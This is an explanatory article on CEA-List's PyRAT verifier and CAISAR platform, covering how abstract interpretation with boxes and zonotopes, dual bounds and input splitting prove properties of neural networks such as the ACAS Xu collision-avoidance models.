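# PyRAT and CAISAR: the French atomic energy commission's tools for proving properties of neural networks

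## What are PyRAT and CAISAR, and what problem do they address?

PyRAT and CAISAR are software tools for proving that a trained neural network behaves within stated limits. Both are built by CEA-List, a software research institute of the French atomic energy commission (CEA). PyRAT, short for Python Reachability Assessment Tool, takes a network and a region of possible inputs and computes bounds that the outputs cannot cross for any input in that region. CAISAR, short for Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness, lets users specify what a network should do, then translates the specification and passes it to PyRAT or another verification program.

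PyRAT is a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. Demand for verifiers comes from industries such as aviation, energy and car making, where a malfunction can kill people or cost a great deal of money. For several decades, engineers in such industries have used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about programs, as part of the evidence that ordinary software meets its specification. These methods are hard to apply to neural networks, whose behaviour nobody writes down line by line.

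### What a network computes, and why testing it is not enough

A neural network is a function. A list of numbers goes in and another list comes out. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give the rule for one layer of the common kind:

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

Here Vᵢ₋₁ is the column of values from the previous layer, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and Bᵢ is a column of constants. The expression inside the brackets is linear, using only multiplication and addition. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces each negative number with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Training fixes the weights and constants, after which the network is one long formula. Some networks use smoother functions instead, but the ReLU is very common and most of the theory starts from it.

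The ReLU units put kinks in the function the network computes. Without them, the layers would collapse into a single linear map, and most questions about it would be easy to answer. Katz and colleagues use a toy network with one input, two hidden units and one output that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Its output always equals its input, but one unit is active when x is positive and the other when x is negative. A person can work this out by hand for two units, but not for a few hundred.

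The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues worked on an early prototype consisting of 45 networks, each with 8 layers and 300 ReLU units. The five inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, the direction in which it lies, its heading, its speed and the speed of one's own aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

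Running such a network many times cannot, in practice, cover every possible encounter. A laptop can quickly test ten values for each of the five inputs, which makes 100,000 encounters, but infinitely many others lie between neighbouring points of that grid. Although a computer can represent only finitely many of these, five 32-bit inputs still allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Images have far more possible inputs. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and trying just two settings of each would take 2³⁰⁷² runs.

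Katz and colleagues point out that neural networks can react wrongly to even slight changes in their inputs. So although a network that is right at two nearby points is often right in between, a safety engineer can't assume that it is.

Testing still finds real faults. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, used a testing tool called AIMOS to check whether all 45 ACAS Xu networks gave mirrored advice when the encounters were mirrored. When the original advice was "clear of conflict", the networks gave the matching answer 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 99.8% for a right turn. The test revealed a weakness and measured how often it appeared among the inputs tried, but even a score of 100% would not have proved that the networks give matching answers on other inputs.

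### Properties, and what it means to prove one

The property to be proved is a statement of the form "if the input lies in this region, the output lies in that one". *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) expresses this in terms of sets. Let X be the set of inputs in question, Y the set of acceptable outputs, and N(X) the reachable set, which contains all outputs that the network N produces from inputs in X. The property holds if and only if N(X) ⊆ Y, meaning that every reachable output is acceptable.

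Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. In that situation the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold. In numbers:

- intruder distance of at least 55,947.691 (feet, so about 17 km)
- own speed of at least 1,145 and intruder speed of at most 60 (both in feet per second)
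- required output: a "clear of conflict" score of at most 1,500

The property leaves the two angles free, so it covers an intruder in any direction and on any heading. It puts a ceiling on only one score, and since the lowest score wins, a network could satisfy the property and still advise a turn. Other properties in the set deal with the advice itself, for instance that the networks never give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

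Such properties can be written because each input is a physical quantity with a plain meaning. ACAS Xu even has a complete lookup table of the right advice to compare the networks against. With photographs, however, nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. As Lemesle and colleagues observe, anyone who could define the correct answer for every input would have already solved the task they wanted the network for.

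So for images and sound the field mostly settles for a more modest property, local robustness. It takes one given input x₀, say a particular photograph, and a size of change ε, and requires that no change smaller than that size alters the network's decision:

for every x′ with ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: arg maxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ = arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ

‖x₀ − x′‖∞ is the largest difference in any single input value, so each pixel may move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. The arg max picks out the class with the highest score. X is then a small box around x₀, and Y is the set of outputs with the same highest-scoring class. For a network that predicts a quantity instead of a class, the output must change by no more than a set threshold.

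The definition of local robustness does not mention the true label, so a network that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every nearby image, is locally robust there. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* gives the example of verifying that a network still recognises road signs in rain or low light. That is a fair description of the ambition, but to prove it, someone must first define "rain" as a precise region of inputs, and a box of size ε around a dry photograph is unlikely to be that region.

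Some people in neural network verification think the field has relied too heavily on local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) accepts that local robustness became popular because it is well defined even when a full specification is out of reach, but argues that verification needs languages for richer properties. That argument is a large part of the case for CAISAR.

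### Sound, complete, and the counterexample

A property is a claim about every input in a region, so a single input can refute it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the general claim as ∀x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x), x), where P describes the allowed inputs, f is the program and Q is the requirement on its result. Its negation is ∃x, P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x), x), which means that some allowed input, called a counterexample, gives a result that violates Q. Many verifiers search for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the property. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

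A "proved" result is harder to check independently, so researchers put great weight on soundness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Lemesle and colleagues call this "correct" and claim that it applies to both "true" and "false" answers from PyRAT. They say PyRAT gives either answer only when it has been mathematically established, and may otherwise return "unknown".

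PyRAT can return that third answer because it computes a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set, rather than the exact reachable set. If the larger set lies within the acceptable outputs, so does the reachable set, and the property holds. If it doesn't, the network may violate the property, or the larger set may include unacceptable outputs that the network can't produce. One such computation isn't always enough to determine which.

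A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound and one that answered "yes" to everything would be complete. PyRAT is complete only for ReLU networks, and only when it keeps splitting undecided problems into smaller ones. Even then, reaching an answer may take too long to be practical.

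### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method can always find one or rule them all out in a manageable time as networks grow.

ReLU units make a network's properties hard to prove. Each unit passes its input through if the input is positive and outputs zero if it is negative. Fixing which case applies to every unit makes the network linear, and its properties are then easy to check. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network.

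This is a worst case, and verifiers depend on ordinary problems being easier. The two units in the toy network above have four possible combinations, but only two occur when x is not 0, since x cannot be positive and negative at once. Katz and colleagues found that a search can also ignore or discard many of the units in larger networks, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

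Lemesle and colleagues describe three families of method.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is a technique from program verification that combines a search over logical cases with a solver for arithmetic. To verify a network, an SMT solver takes the network's equations and the negation of the property as constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that no solution exists. *Reluplex* uses this approach, extending the simplex algorithm, the classical method for linear constraints, to networks with ReLU units. It lets the units temporarily hold inconsistent values, repairs them as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

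Mixed-integer programming (MIP) turns the same question into an optimisation problem. For each ReLU unit, a 0-or-1 variable records which case the unit is in, and a solver looks for the worst output the constraints permit. Both methods are designed to give exact answers, and both require a lot of computation.

Abstract interpretation trades exactness for speed. It encloses all the inputs in a simple shape and computes how each layer of the network transforms that shape, enlarging it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to track. PyRAT belongs to this family, and the kinds of shape it can use (its abstract domains) largely determine how precise its results are. The families now overlap, however. PyRAT can also split ReLU units into cases, an idea that goes back to *Reluplex*, and one of its domains finishes by passing a mixed-integer problem to an external solver.

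### Where the tools come from

CEA-List already had experience with abstract interpretation, and its best-known product in this area is Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues report that when neural networks were converted to C code, Frama-C's analysis plug-in, EVA, did not scale even on simple questions about which outputs a network can reach. A naive Python tool written specifically for neural networks soon outperformed it. Neural networks lack the loops and memory allocation that make ordinary code hard to analyse, but their huge matrices create a different difficulty.

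PyRAT has been under development since 2019. CEA's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) traces it to a request from the engineering company Technip Energies and describes it as the principle behind Frama-C, adapted to Python. PyRAT uses Frama-C's method and is written in Python, but it analyses neural networks rather than Python source code. It usually reads the network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks. PyRAT's website, CEA's *PyRAT sails in to verify your neural networks*, also cites the developers' difficulty connecting existing verifiers to their networks as a motive.

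CAISAR addresses a later problem, which is that there were too many verifiers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted more than 20 tools that researchers had produced, upgraded or abandoned in under five years, with different input formats and with strengths that varied from problem to problem. They designed CAISAR as a single entry point to such tools. They built it on Why3, an established platform for program proof, and adopted its specification language, WhyML. According to the change log in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025), the first public release came on 13 July 2022. The team presented the platform at a workshop in Vienna less than two weeks later. Version 5.0 came out in December 2025, and a newer copy of OCaml's *package caisar* lists version 6.0.

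PyRAT does the proofs itself and can run alone. It takes a network and a property, written either in VNN-LIB, the standard file format for properties, or in its own notation, and returns an answer. CAISAR leaves the proving to outside programs, which its user has to install separately. By 2025 it could translate properties for nine tools, including the winners of the yearly verification competition in which PyRAT also takes part. It accepts some properties that VNN-LIB cannot express, such as a comparison between two networks, and it handles support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as well as neural networks.

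The PyRAT and CAISAR teams overlap, and Augustin Lemesle has worked on both tools. He, Julien Lehmann and Tristan Le Gall are PyRAT's main current contributors, and Serge Durand and Samuel Akinwande are past contributors. Lemesle also co-wrote the first CAISAR paper. The 2025 CAISAR paper is by Michele Alberti, François Bobot, Julien Girard-Satabin, Alban Grastien, Aymeric Varasse and Zakaria Chihani. CEA-List's package file, *caisar.opam*, lists the AISER team of the institute's Software Safety and Security Laboratory as maintainer. Much of the funding is public. The French state supported PyRAT through its France 2030 programme, and European research and defence funds also contributed. CAISAR grew out of Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI.

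CAISAR is open source under version 2.1 of the GNU Lesser General Public License, so anyone can read how it turns a property into a query. CEA-List also releases Frama-C and several other tools under open licences, according to its *Open-source tools, vectors of innovation*. PyRAT is closed source, though CEA can make it available free of charge under an academic licence for research and teaching. Most outsiders therefore have to judge it by its published algorithms and the answers it gives.

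## How does PyRAT compute the outputs a network can produce?

PyRAT passes its enclosing shape through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, a rule turns the current shape into a new one, which must include every value the layer can produce from the current shape. If every rule meets this condition, the last shape contains the whole reachable set N(X), however deep the network is. Lemesle and colleagues take this argument from the theory of abstract interpretation. This argument lets PyRAT's developers add a new kind of layer by proving only that layer's rule safe.

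A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output is enough to show how the abstract domains differ:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1

The true range of y is [0, 2]. Neither term can be negative, and both are 0 when x₁ is −1. If both units are active, the x₂ terms cancel and y is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and neither can exceed 2.

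### Boxes

The box domain keeps one interval for each value in the network. To pass intervals through a linear layer, PyRAT splits the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻. With l and u for the lower and upper ends of the incoming intervals and B for the layer's constants:

new lower end = W⁺l + W⁻u + B

new upper end = W⁺u + W⁻l + B

A negative weight turns a large input into a small output, so l and u change places in the W⁻ terms. ReLU never decreases, so it turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is exact for a single unit. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

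In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and the box result for y is [0, 4], whose upper end is twice the true maximum. y could reach 4 only if both units output 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The intervals don't record how the two units depend on each other. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler case: if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2]. The units of a fully connected layer all depend on the same inputs, so a box analysis loses precision in this way at every layer.

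### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of those dependencies. Each value is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns that range over [−1, 1]:

xᵢ = cᵢ + Gᵢ₁e₁ + Gᵢ₂e₂ + … + Gᵢₘeₘ

The weights Gᵢⱼ are called generators. Goubault and Putot's *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (2009) describes each symbol as an independent component of the uncertainty about a quantity. When the same symbol occurs in two quantities, it shows that they vary together. Goubault and Putot applied related ideas to ordinary programs at CEA-List years before PyRAT existed, in *Under-approximations of computations in real numbers based on generalized affine arithmetic*.

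Any box can be written as a zonotope with one symbol per input, so the interval [l, u] becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)e. To convert a zonotope back to intervals, PyRAT adds up the absolute values of the generators' entries for each xᵢ, which places xᵢ between cᵢ − Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ| and cᵢ + Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|.

The analysis handles linear layers exactly. The new centre is Wc + B and the new generators are WG, so terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the analysis, and x − x becomes e − e = 0. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two ReLU units receive e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂.

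A ReLU unit whose input stays on one side of zero is also exact, because it is linear there. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, where l is below 0 and u is above it. The graph then has a kink, which a zonotope can't follow exactly. PyRAT encloses the graph in a sloping band and adds a new noise symbol for the position within the band:

y = ax + b/2 + (b/2)eₙₑw, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l)

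The upper edge of the band is the line y = ax + b, which joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower edge is the parallel line through the origin, y = ax, which never rises above the graph because a lies between 0 and 1. The middle of the band is the line y = ax + b/2, and the new symbol covers a distance of b/2 on either side.

For both units in the example, l = −2 and u = 2, which gives a = ½ and b = 1:

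ReLU(x₁ + x₂) → ½ + ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₃

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) → ½ + ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½e₄

y → 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄

The e₂ terms cancel, just as x₂ cancels when both units are active. The generators of y add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the box's 4, but the lower bound is worse. A sum of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative, but the bound is negative because the lower edge of the band passes below zero wherever x is negative.

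By default, PyRAT runs the box domain alongside the others and intersects the results, which gives [0, 3] here. In a deeper network, the intersection also tightens l and u for later layers, which makes their bands thinner and sometimes lets PyRAT prove that a unit is stable and needs no band.

PyRAT takes its ReLU rule from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich and described in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. An independent paper, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), presents a procedure that automatically proves such rules sound, and the procedure succeeded on DeepZ. This result covers the mathematics of the rule but not PyRAT's code.

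A band with any slope s between 0 and 1 encloses the graph if its height is the larger of −sl and (1 − s)u. The slope a = u/(u − l) makes these two values equal and gives the thinnest band. With s = 0, the band is the interval [0, u], as in the box domain. In the example, this band is twice as thick as the thinnest one but never drops below zero. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes that intervals have a single best rule for each function, whereas richer shapes have many rules, none of which is better than all the others. He calls designing such rules an art because it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

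### Sigmoid and other curves

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1. It has no straight pieces, so it needs a band and a new noise symbol whatever l and u are. The slope of the band is again that of the line joining the two ends of the graph:

a = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l)

The position of the band depends on how far the curve strays from a line of that slope. Let M be the largest value of σ(x) − ax for x between l and u, and m the smallest. Then ax + m ≤ σ(x) ≤ ax + M over the whole interval, and the rule is:

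y = ax + (M + m)/2 + ((M − m)/2)eₙₑw

To find M and m, it is enough to check a few points. The expression σ(x) − ax has the same value at both ends of the interval, because of how a was chosen. Anywhere else, an extreme can occur only where the curve's own slope, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), equals a. Solving that equation gives two points:

x = ±ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with r = √(1 − 4a)

Each point counts only if it falls inside [l, u]. *PaRoT* (2020), which describes a framework for training robust networks, derives the same points from a quadratic equation.

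On the interval [−2, 2], a is about 0.190 and the two points are about ±1.07. M is then about 0.541 and m about 0.459, so the rule is y = 0.190x + 0.5 + 0.041eₙₑw. The sigmoid formula that Lemesle and colleagues print gives a half-width of only 0.020 on the same interval, which would leave part of the curve outside the band. The formula divides by two one time too many, and its centre is also wrong on intervals that are not symmetric about zero. This looks like a mistake in the write-up. PyRAT itself may well use the correct formula, but outsiders can't check.

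The thinnest band isn't always usable. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, divides exponentials by their sum, so a verifier must establish that the sum is positive. But on the interval [0, 4], the thinnest band around exp(x) reaches down to about −21 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) avoids this by limiting the point t where the band's lower edge touches the curve. If t is at most l + 1, where l is the lower end of the interval, that edge stays at or above zero. This makes the band thicker but keeps the later division possible.

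### Keeping the number of noise symbols down

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, which PyRAT must carry through all later layers. A zonotope with d values and m symbols has d × m generators, so every operation takes at least that many steps. A large network can have many thousands of units, so PyRAT merges symbols when there are too many. Users can set the limit.

The usual way to merge is to put a box around the part of the zonotope that the unwanted symbols describe. Take two values with four symbols between them:

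p = e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃ + 0.1e₄

q = e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃ − 0.1e₄

Merging e₂, e₃ and e₄ leaves p = e₁ + 0.3e₅ and q = e₁ + 0.3e₆, with three symbols instead of four. The ranges of p and q are still [−1.3, 1.3], but p − q, which was 0.2e₄ and lay within ±0.2, now lies within ±0.6. The result is still a safe enclosure, but it has lost part of the relation between the two values.

It makes sense to merge small generators and keep the large ones, as Girard's standard method from control theory does. According to *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), this method tends to be loose because it adds many small generators together along fixed axes. The paper proposes rotating the coordinates to suit the discarded generators before enclosing them in a box. *RAZeR* (2026) describes Scott's approach, which fits the surplus generators into a box aligned with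 some of the kept ones and then lengthens those, so it needs no new symbols. PyRAT has several such heuristics, and Lemesle and colleagues cite a criterion by Masahide Kashiwagi for choosing which symbols to merge.

### Constrained zonotopes

The zonotope result for the example was −1 at the lower end because the band around each ReLU includes points that the function can never reach. Two facts about every ReLU rule them out: the output is at least 0, and it is at least as large as the input. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope together with a list of such inequalities on its noise symbols:

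Aₖ₁e₁ + Aₖ₂e₂ + … + Aₖₘeₘ + dₖ ≥ 0, for each constraint k

PyRAT keeps the same band and adds the two inequalities for every unstable unit, which cut the band down to a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and half the band's area. Linear layers change only the centre and the generators. The constraints carry over unchanged because they apply to the noise symbols, not to the values in any one layer.

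Finding the range of a value is now harder. Without constraints, each symbol can go to whichever end of [−1, 1] is worst. With them, some combinations are forbidden, and the lowest value of c + Σⱼgⱼeⱼ is the solution of an optimisation problem. Lemesle and colleagues decided against a standard solver because such solvers struggle with large networks and can return slightly wrong answers through rounding. They use a dual formula instead. It assigns each constraint a multiplier λₖ, which may be any number that is not negative:

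lower bound = c − Σₖλₖdₖ − Σⱼ|gⱼ − ΣₖλₖAₖⱼ|

The formula is valid for any such multipliers. Every allowed setting of the symbols makes the left-hand side of each constraint zero or positive, so subtracting λₖ times that left-hand side from the value can't raise it. The formula gives the minimum of the result over all settings of the symbols, including the forbidden ones, so the true minimum can't be smaller than what the formula gives.

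In the example, the constraints that say each ReLU output is at least 0 are:

½ + ½e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₃ ≥ 0

½ + ½e₁ − ½e₂ + ½e₄ ≥ 0

With both multipliers at 0, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, the same bound as the plain zonotope. With both at ½, it gives −½. With both at 1, the sum of the two constraints matches 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄ term by term, so the absolute values are all zero and the bound is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Raising the multipliers further loosens the bound. With both at 2, it is −3, which is still valid but useless.

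PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train neural networks, except that it maximizes instead of minimizing. Because the problem is linear, the best multipliers give the exact minimum over the constrained zonotope. If PyRAT stops the search early, the bound is looser but still correct. PyRAT computes upper bounds the same way, with the signs reversed.

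The constraints do not improve the upper bound of 3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each unit receives 1 and should output 1, but the triangle allows anything up to 1.5, and two such units add up to 3. So the final range is [0, 3], which PyRAT already had from intersecting the box and the zonotope. The constraints are more useful when a property relates several values. Suppose the property is that y is never less than half of x₁, or 2y − x₁ ≥ 0, which is true. Boxes and plain zonotopes both give 2y − x₁ a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the property. With a multiplier of 3/2 on each "at least 0" constraint and ½ on each "at least the input" constraint, the dual formula gives a lower bound of exactly 0, which proves it.

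*Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes that boxing a subset of the generators does not work directly on constrained zonotopes, because the same symbols also appear in the constraints, so other reduction methods are needed.

### Hybrid zonotopes

All the shapes so far are convex, which means that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The graph of a ReLU over an unstable range is a bent line, and no convex shape can match it. Hybrid zonotopes solve this by adding a second kind of noise symbol that can only be −1 or 1:

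x = c + Ge + Hf, where each eⱼ lies in [−1, 1], each fⱼ is −1 or 1, and Ae + Ff = d

When the binary symbols f are fixed, a hybrid zonotope becomes an ordinary constrained zonotope, whose constraints here are equations instead of inequalities. A hybrid zonotope with n binary symbols is therefore a union of up to 2ⁿ constrained zonotopes. For one ReLU, a single binary symbol switches between the flat and sloping pieces of its graph.

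Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a network with n ReLU units has an exact representation with 4n continuous symbols, n binary symbols and 3n constraints. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 units, that gives 1,200 continuous symbols, 300 binary symbols and 900 constraints. The user must fix an input range for the ReLU units in advance, and *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that this range has to be large enough. Linear layers work as before, with W multiplying c, G and H. Because the representation is exact, it can be reused for many input regions without a new analysis for each.

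Building the hybrid zonotope takes little computation. Finding the largest output can take much more, because it depends on which of the 2ⁿ combinations of the n binary symbols gives the highest value. PyRAT leaves this mixed-integer problem to an external solver. The example has only four combinations, and the result is the true range, [0, 2].

Winninger and colleagues show that the dual formula extends to hybrid zonotopes and avoids the integer solver. But it loses much of the benefit of binary symbols. The minimum of a linear expression always occurs with each symbol at −1 or 1, so the dual bound is the same whether a symbol can take only those two values or anything in between. Winninger and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds may be excessively loose and leave tightening them to future work. They also found that memory was a problem, with 1,000 variables and 1,000 noise symbols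 taking about 10 GB, or 300 MB once they stored only the non-zero entries.

### Rewriting the network first

PyRAT also changes the network before the analysis, in ways that leave its answers unchanged but make the bounds tighter. The first rewrite concerns properties that compare outputs. Lemesle and colleagues use this example, where the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the zonotope analysis ends with:

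y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2

y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁

The separate ranges of y₀, [−7, 3], and y₁, [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't prove the property. The difference y₀ − y₁ is 2e₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0] and proves it. PyRAT therefore adds a final linear layer to the network to compute the differences between outputs, and restates the property in terms of them. This matters for the local robustness of classifiers, which is checked by comparing outputs. The box domain gains nothing from the extra layer because it has no shared symbols to cancel.

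The second rewrite replaces max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. An earlier tool, DNNV, turned it into ReLU units through this identity:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The last two terms, ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), always equal b, but a zonotope analysis treats them as two separate unstable units. If b lies in [−1, 1], the analysis computes their difference as b + ¼e − ¼e′, which adds an error of up to ½ in either direction even though b needs no approximation. PyRAT uses the shorter identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, which needs one ReLU instead of three and makes the convolution a third smaller. For larger patches, PyRAT takes the maximum of each pair of values, then of pairs of the results, and so on.

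### How the shapes perform

Lemesle and colleagues ran PyRAT's domains on four sets of properties. The mooring-line network detects broken anchor lines on offshore platforms and has 75 hidden units. LinearizeNN is a competition benchmark with four inputs, one fewer than ACAS Xu. The CIFAR-100 properties concern the local robustness of a network with 2.5 million parameters on 100 small photographs. The table gives the number of properties each domain proved in a single pass and the total time in seconds.

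| Set (number of properties) | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | Hybrid zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring lines (4) | 0 (0.13 s) | 0 (0.19 s) | 4 (6.28 s) |
| LinearizeNN (60) | 3 (12 s) | 10 (52 s) | 11 (3,182 s) |
| ACAS Xu (186) | 4 (27 s) | 42 (137 s) | 22 (18,184 s) |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0 (100 s) | 8 (262 s) | 0 (all timed out) |

Constrained zonotopes took up to about five times as much computation as plain zonotopes and proved ten times as many ACAS Xu properties. With hybrid zonotopes, which are exact, the integer solver settled every property on the smallest network in seconds. On ACAS Xu it proved fewer properties than constrained zonotopes did, because it usually reached the 116-second time limit before finishing.

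PyRAT has other domains, including polynomial zonotopes and a version of DeepPoly, which gives each unit one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Users can run several domains together, and one CAISAR configuration starts PyRAT with both the polytope and zonotope domains. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the PyRAT team writes that the tool is based on "multiple zonotopic domains" and chooses among domains according to the benchmark.

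Even so, one pass rarely settles a hard property. At least 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties are false and so cannot be proved, but constrained zonotopes also failed to prove well over 90 others in a single pass. PyRAT has to split most of these into smaller problems.

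## What does PyRAT do when the first computation is inconclusive?

When one pass through the network neither proves nor disproves a property, PyRAT can search for a concrete input that violates it. It can also split the problem into smaller ones, which have tighter bounds. In the running example, the true maximum of y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 2, but the zonotope analysis gave an upper bound of 3. A single pass therefore can't prove the property y ≤ 2.5, although it is true.

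### The four answers

PyRAT ends every run with one of four answers:

- "True": the property holds for every input in the region.
- "False": the property fails, and PyRAT supplies a counterexample.
- "Unknown": PyRAT finished its analysis but could not decide with the domains and options it was given.
- "Timeout": the time limit, which the user can set, ran out first.

An "unknown" doesn't indicate whether the property is true or false. In the example, the computed range [0, 3] leaves both y ≤ 2.5 and the false property y ≤ 1.5 undecided. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of the yearly competition, which gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown" or "timeout". The difference can still matter to a user, because a more precise domain may resolve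 an "unknown", while a timeout may only need a longer run.

Once the user turns splitting on, PyRAT almost never returns "unknown". In the algorithms that Lemesle and colleagues publish, it keeps splitting undecided problems until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample, so a property that remains undecided ends in a timeout.

### Looking for a counterexample

An enclosure that lies only partly outside the acceptable outputs does not disprove the property, so PyRAT searches for counterexamples before the analysis starts. It runs the original network on random points from the input region and on points generated by adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input, step by step, to push the output towards a violation. If any of these points breaks the property, PyRAT returns it and stops. Users can tune this search or turn it off.

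Random points work well when violations are common. About 14% of the inputs in the example give y above 1.5, so ten random points have a better than three in four chance of refuting y ≤ 1.5. For y ≤ 1.99, only about one input in 400 is a counterexample, so random sampling is slow. An attack works better here because y equals 2x₁ where both units are active, so the attack raises x₁ until it reaches 1 and y reaches 2. But an attack can get stuck at a point such as x₁ = −0.8, x₂ = 0, because both units output zero there and at all nearby inputs, so there is no slope to follow.

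The analysis can also refute a property by itself, if the whole enclosure lies outside the acceptable outputs. For example, if the property is y ≤ 0.5 and x₁ is restricted to [0.5, 1], the zonotope analysis shows that y is at least 0.8. Every input in that region is therefore a counterexample, and PyRAT returns one.

Other verifiers follow the same order. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs a fixed number of simulations and computes reachable sets only if those find no counterexample, according to its developers' description in the report by Brix and colleagues.

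### Splitting the input region

If the search finds nothing and the analysis is inconclusive, PyRAT can turn to branch and bound, the method of splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones and analysing each. The simplest version splits the inputs:

1. PyRAT puts the whole input region on a list of open problems.
2. It takes one region off the list and analyses it.
3. If the region contains a counterexample, PyRAT answers "false" and stops.
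4. If the property holds there, PyRAT is finished with that region.
5. Otherwise it chooses one input, cuts that input's interval into k equal parts and puts the k new regions on the list.
6. When the list is empty, the answer is "true".

The pieces together cover the original region, so proving the property on every piece proves it for the whole region. A counterexample in any piece is also a counterexample for the original region.

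On the example, the procedure uses k = 2 and cuts the input x₁. The input x₂ always ranges over [−1, 1], and the two ReLU units always receive the same range.

| Interval of x₁ | Range each ReLU receives | Thickness of the band | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | 1 | 3 |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 0.6 | 1.8 |
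| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The first cut proves the property on the left half, where the upper bound of 4/3 is below 2.5, but not on the right half, where the bound is 8/3. Cutting the right half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof after five analyses. Cutting helps because each unit receives a narrower range, so the band that encloses its graph gets thinner. In larger networks, many units also become stable and need no band.

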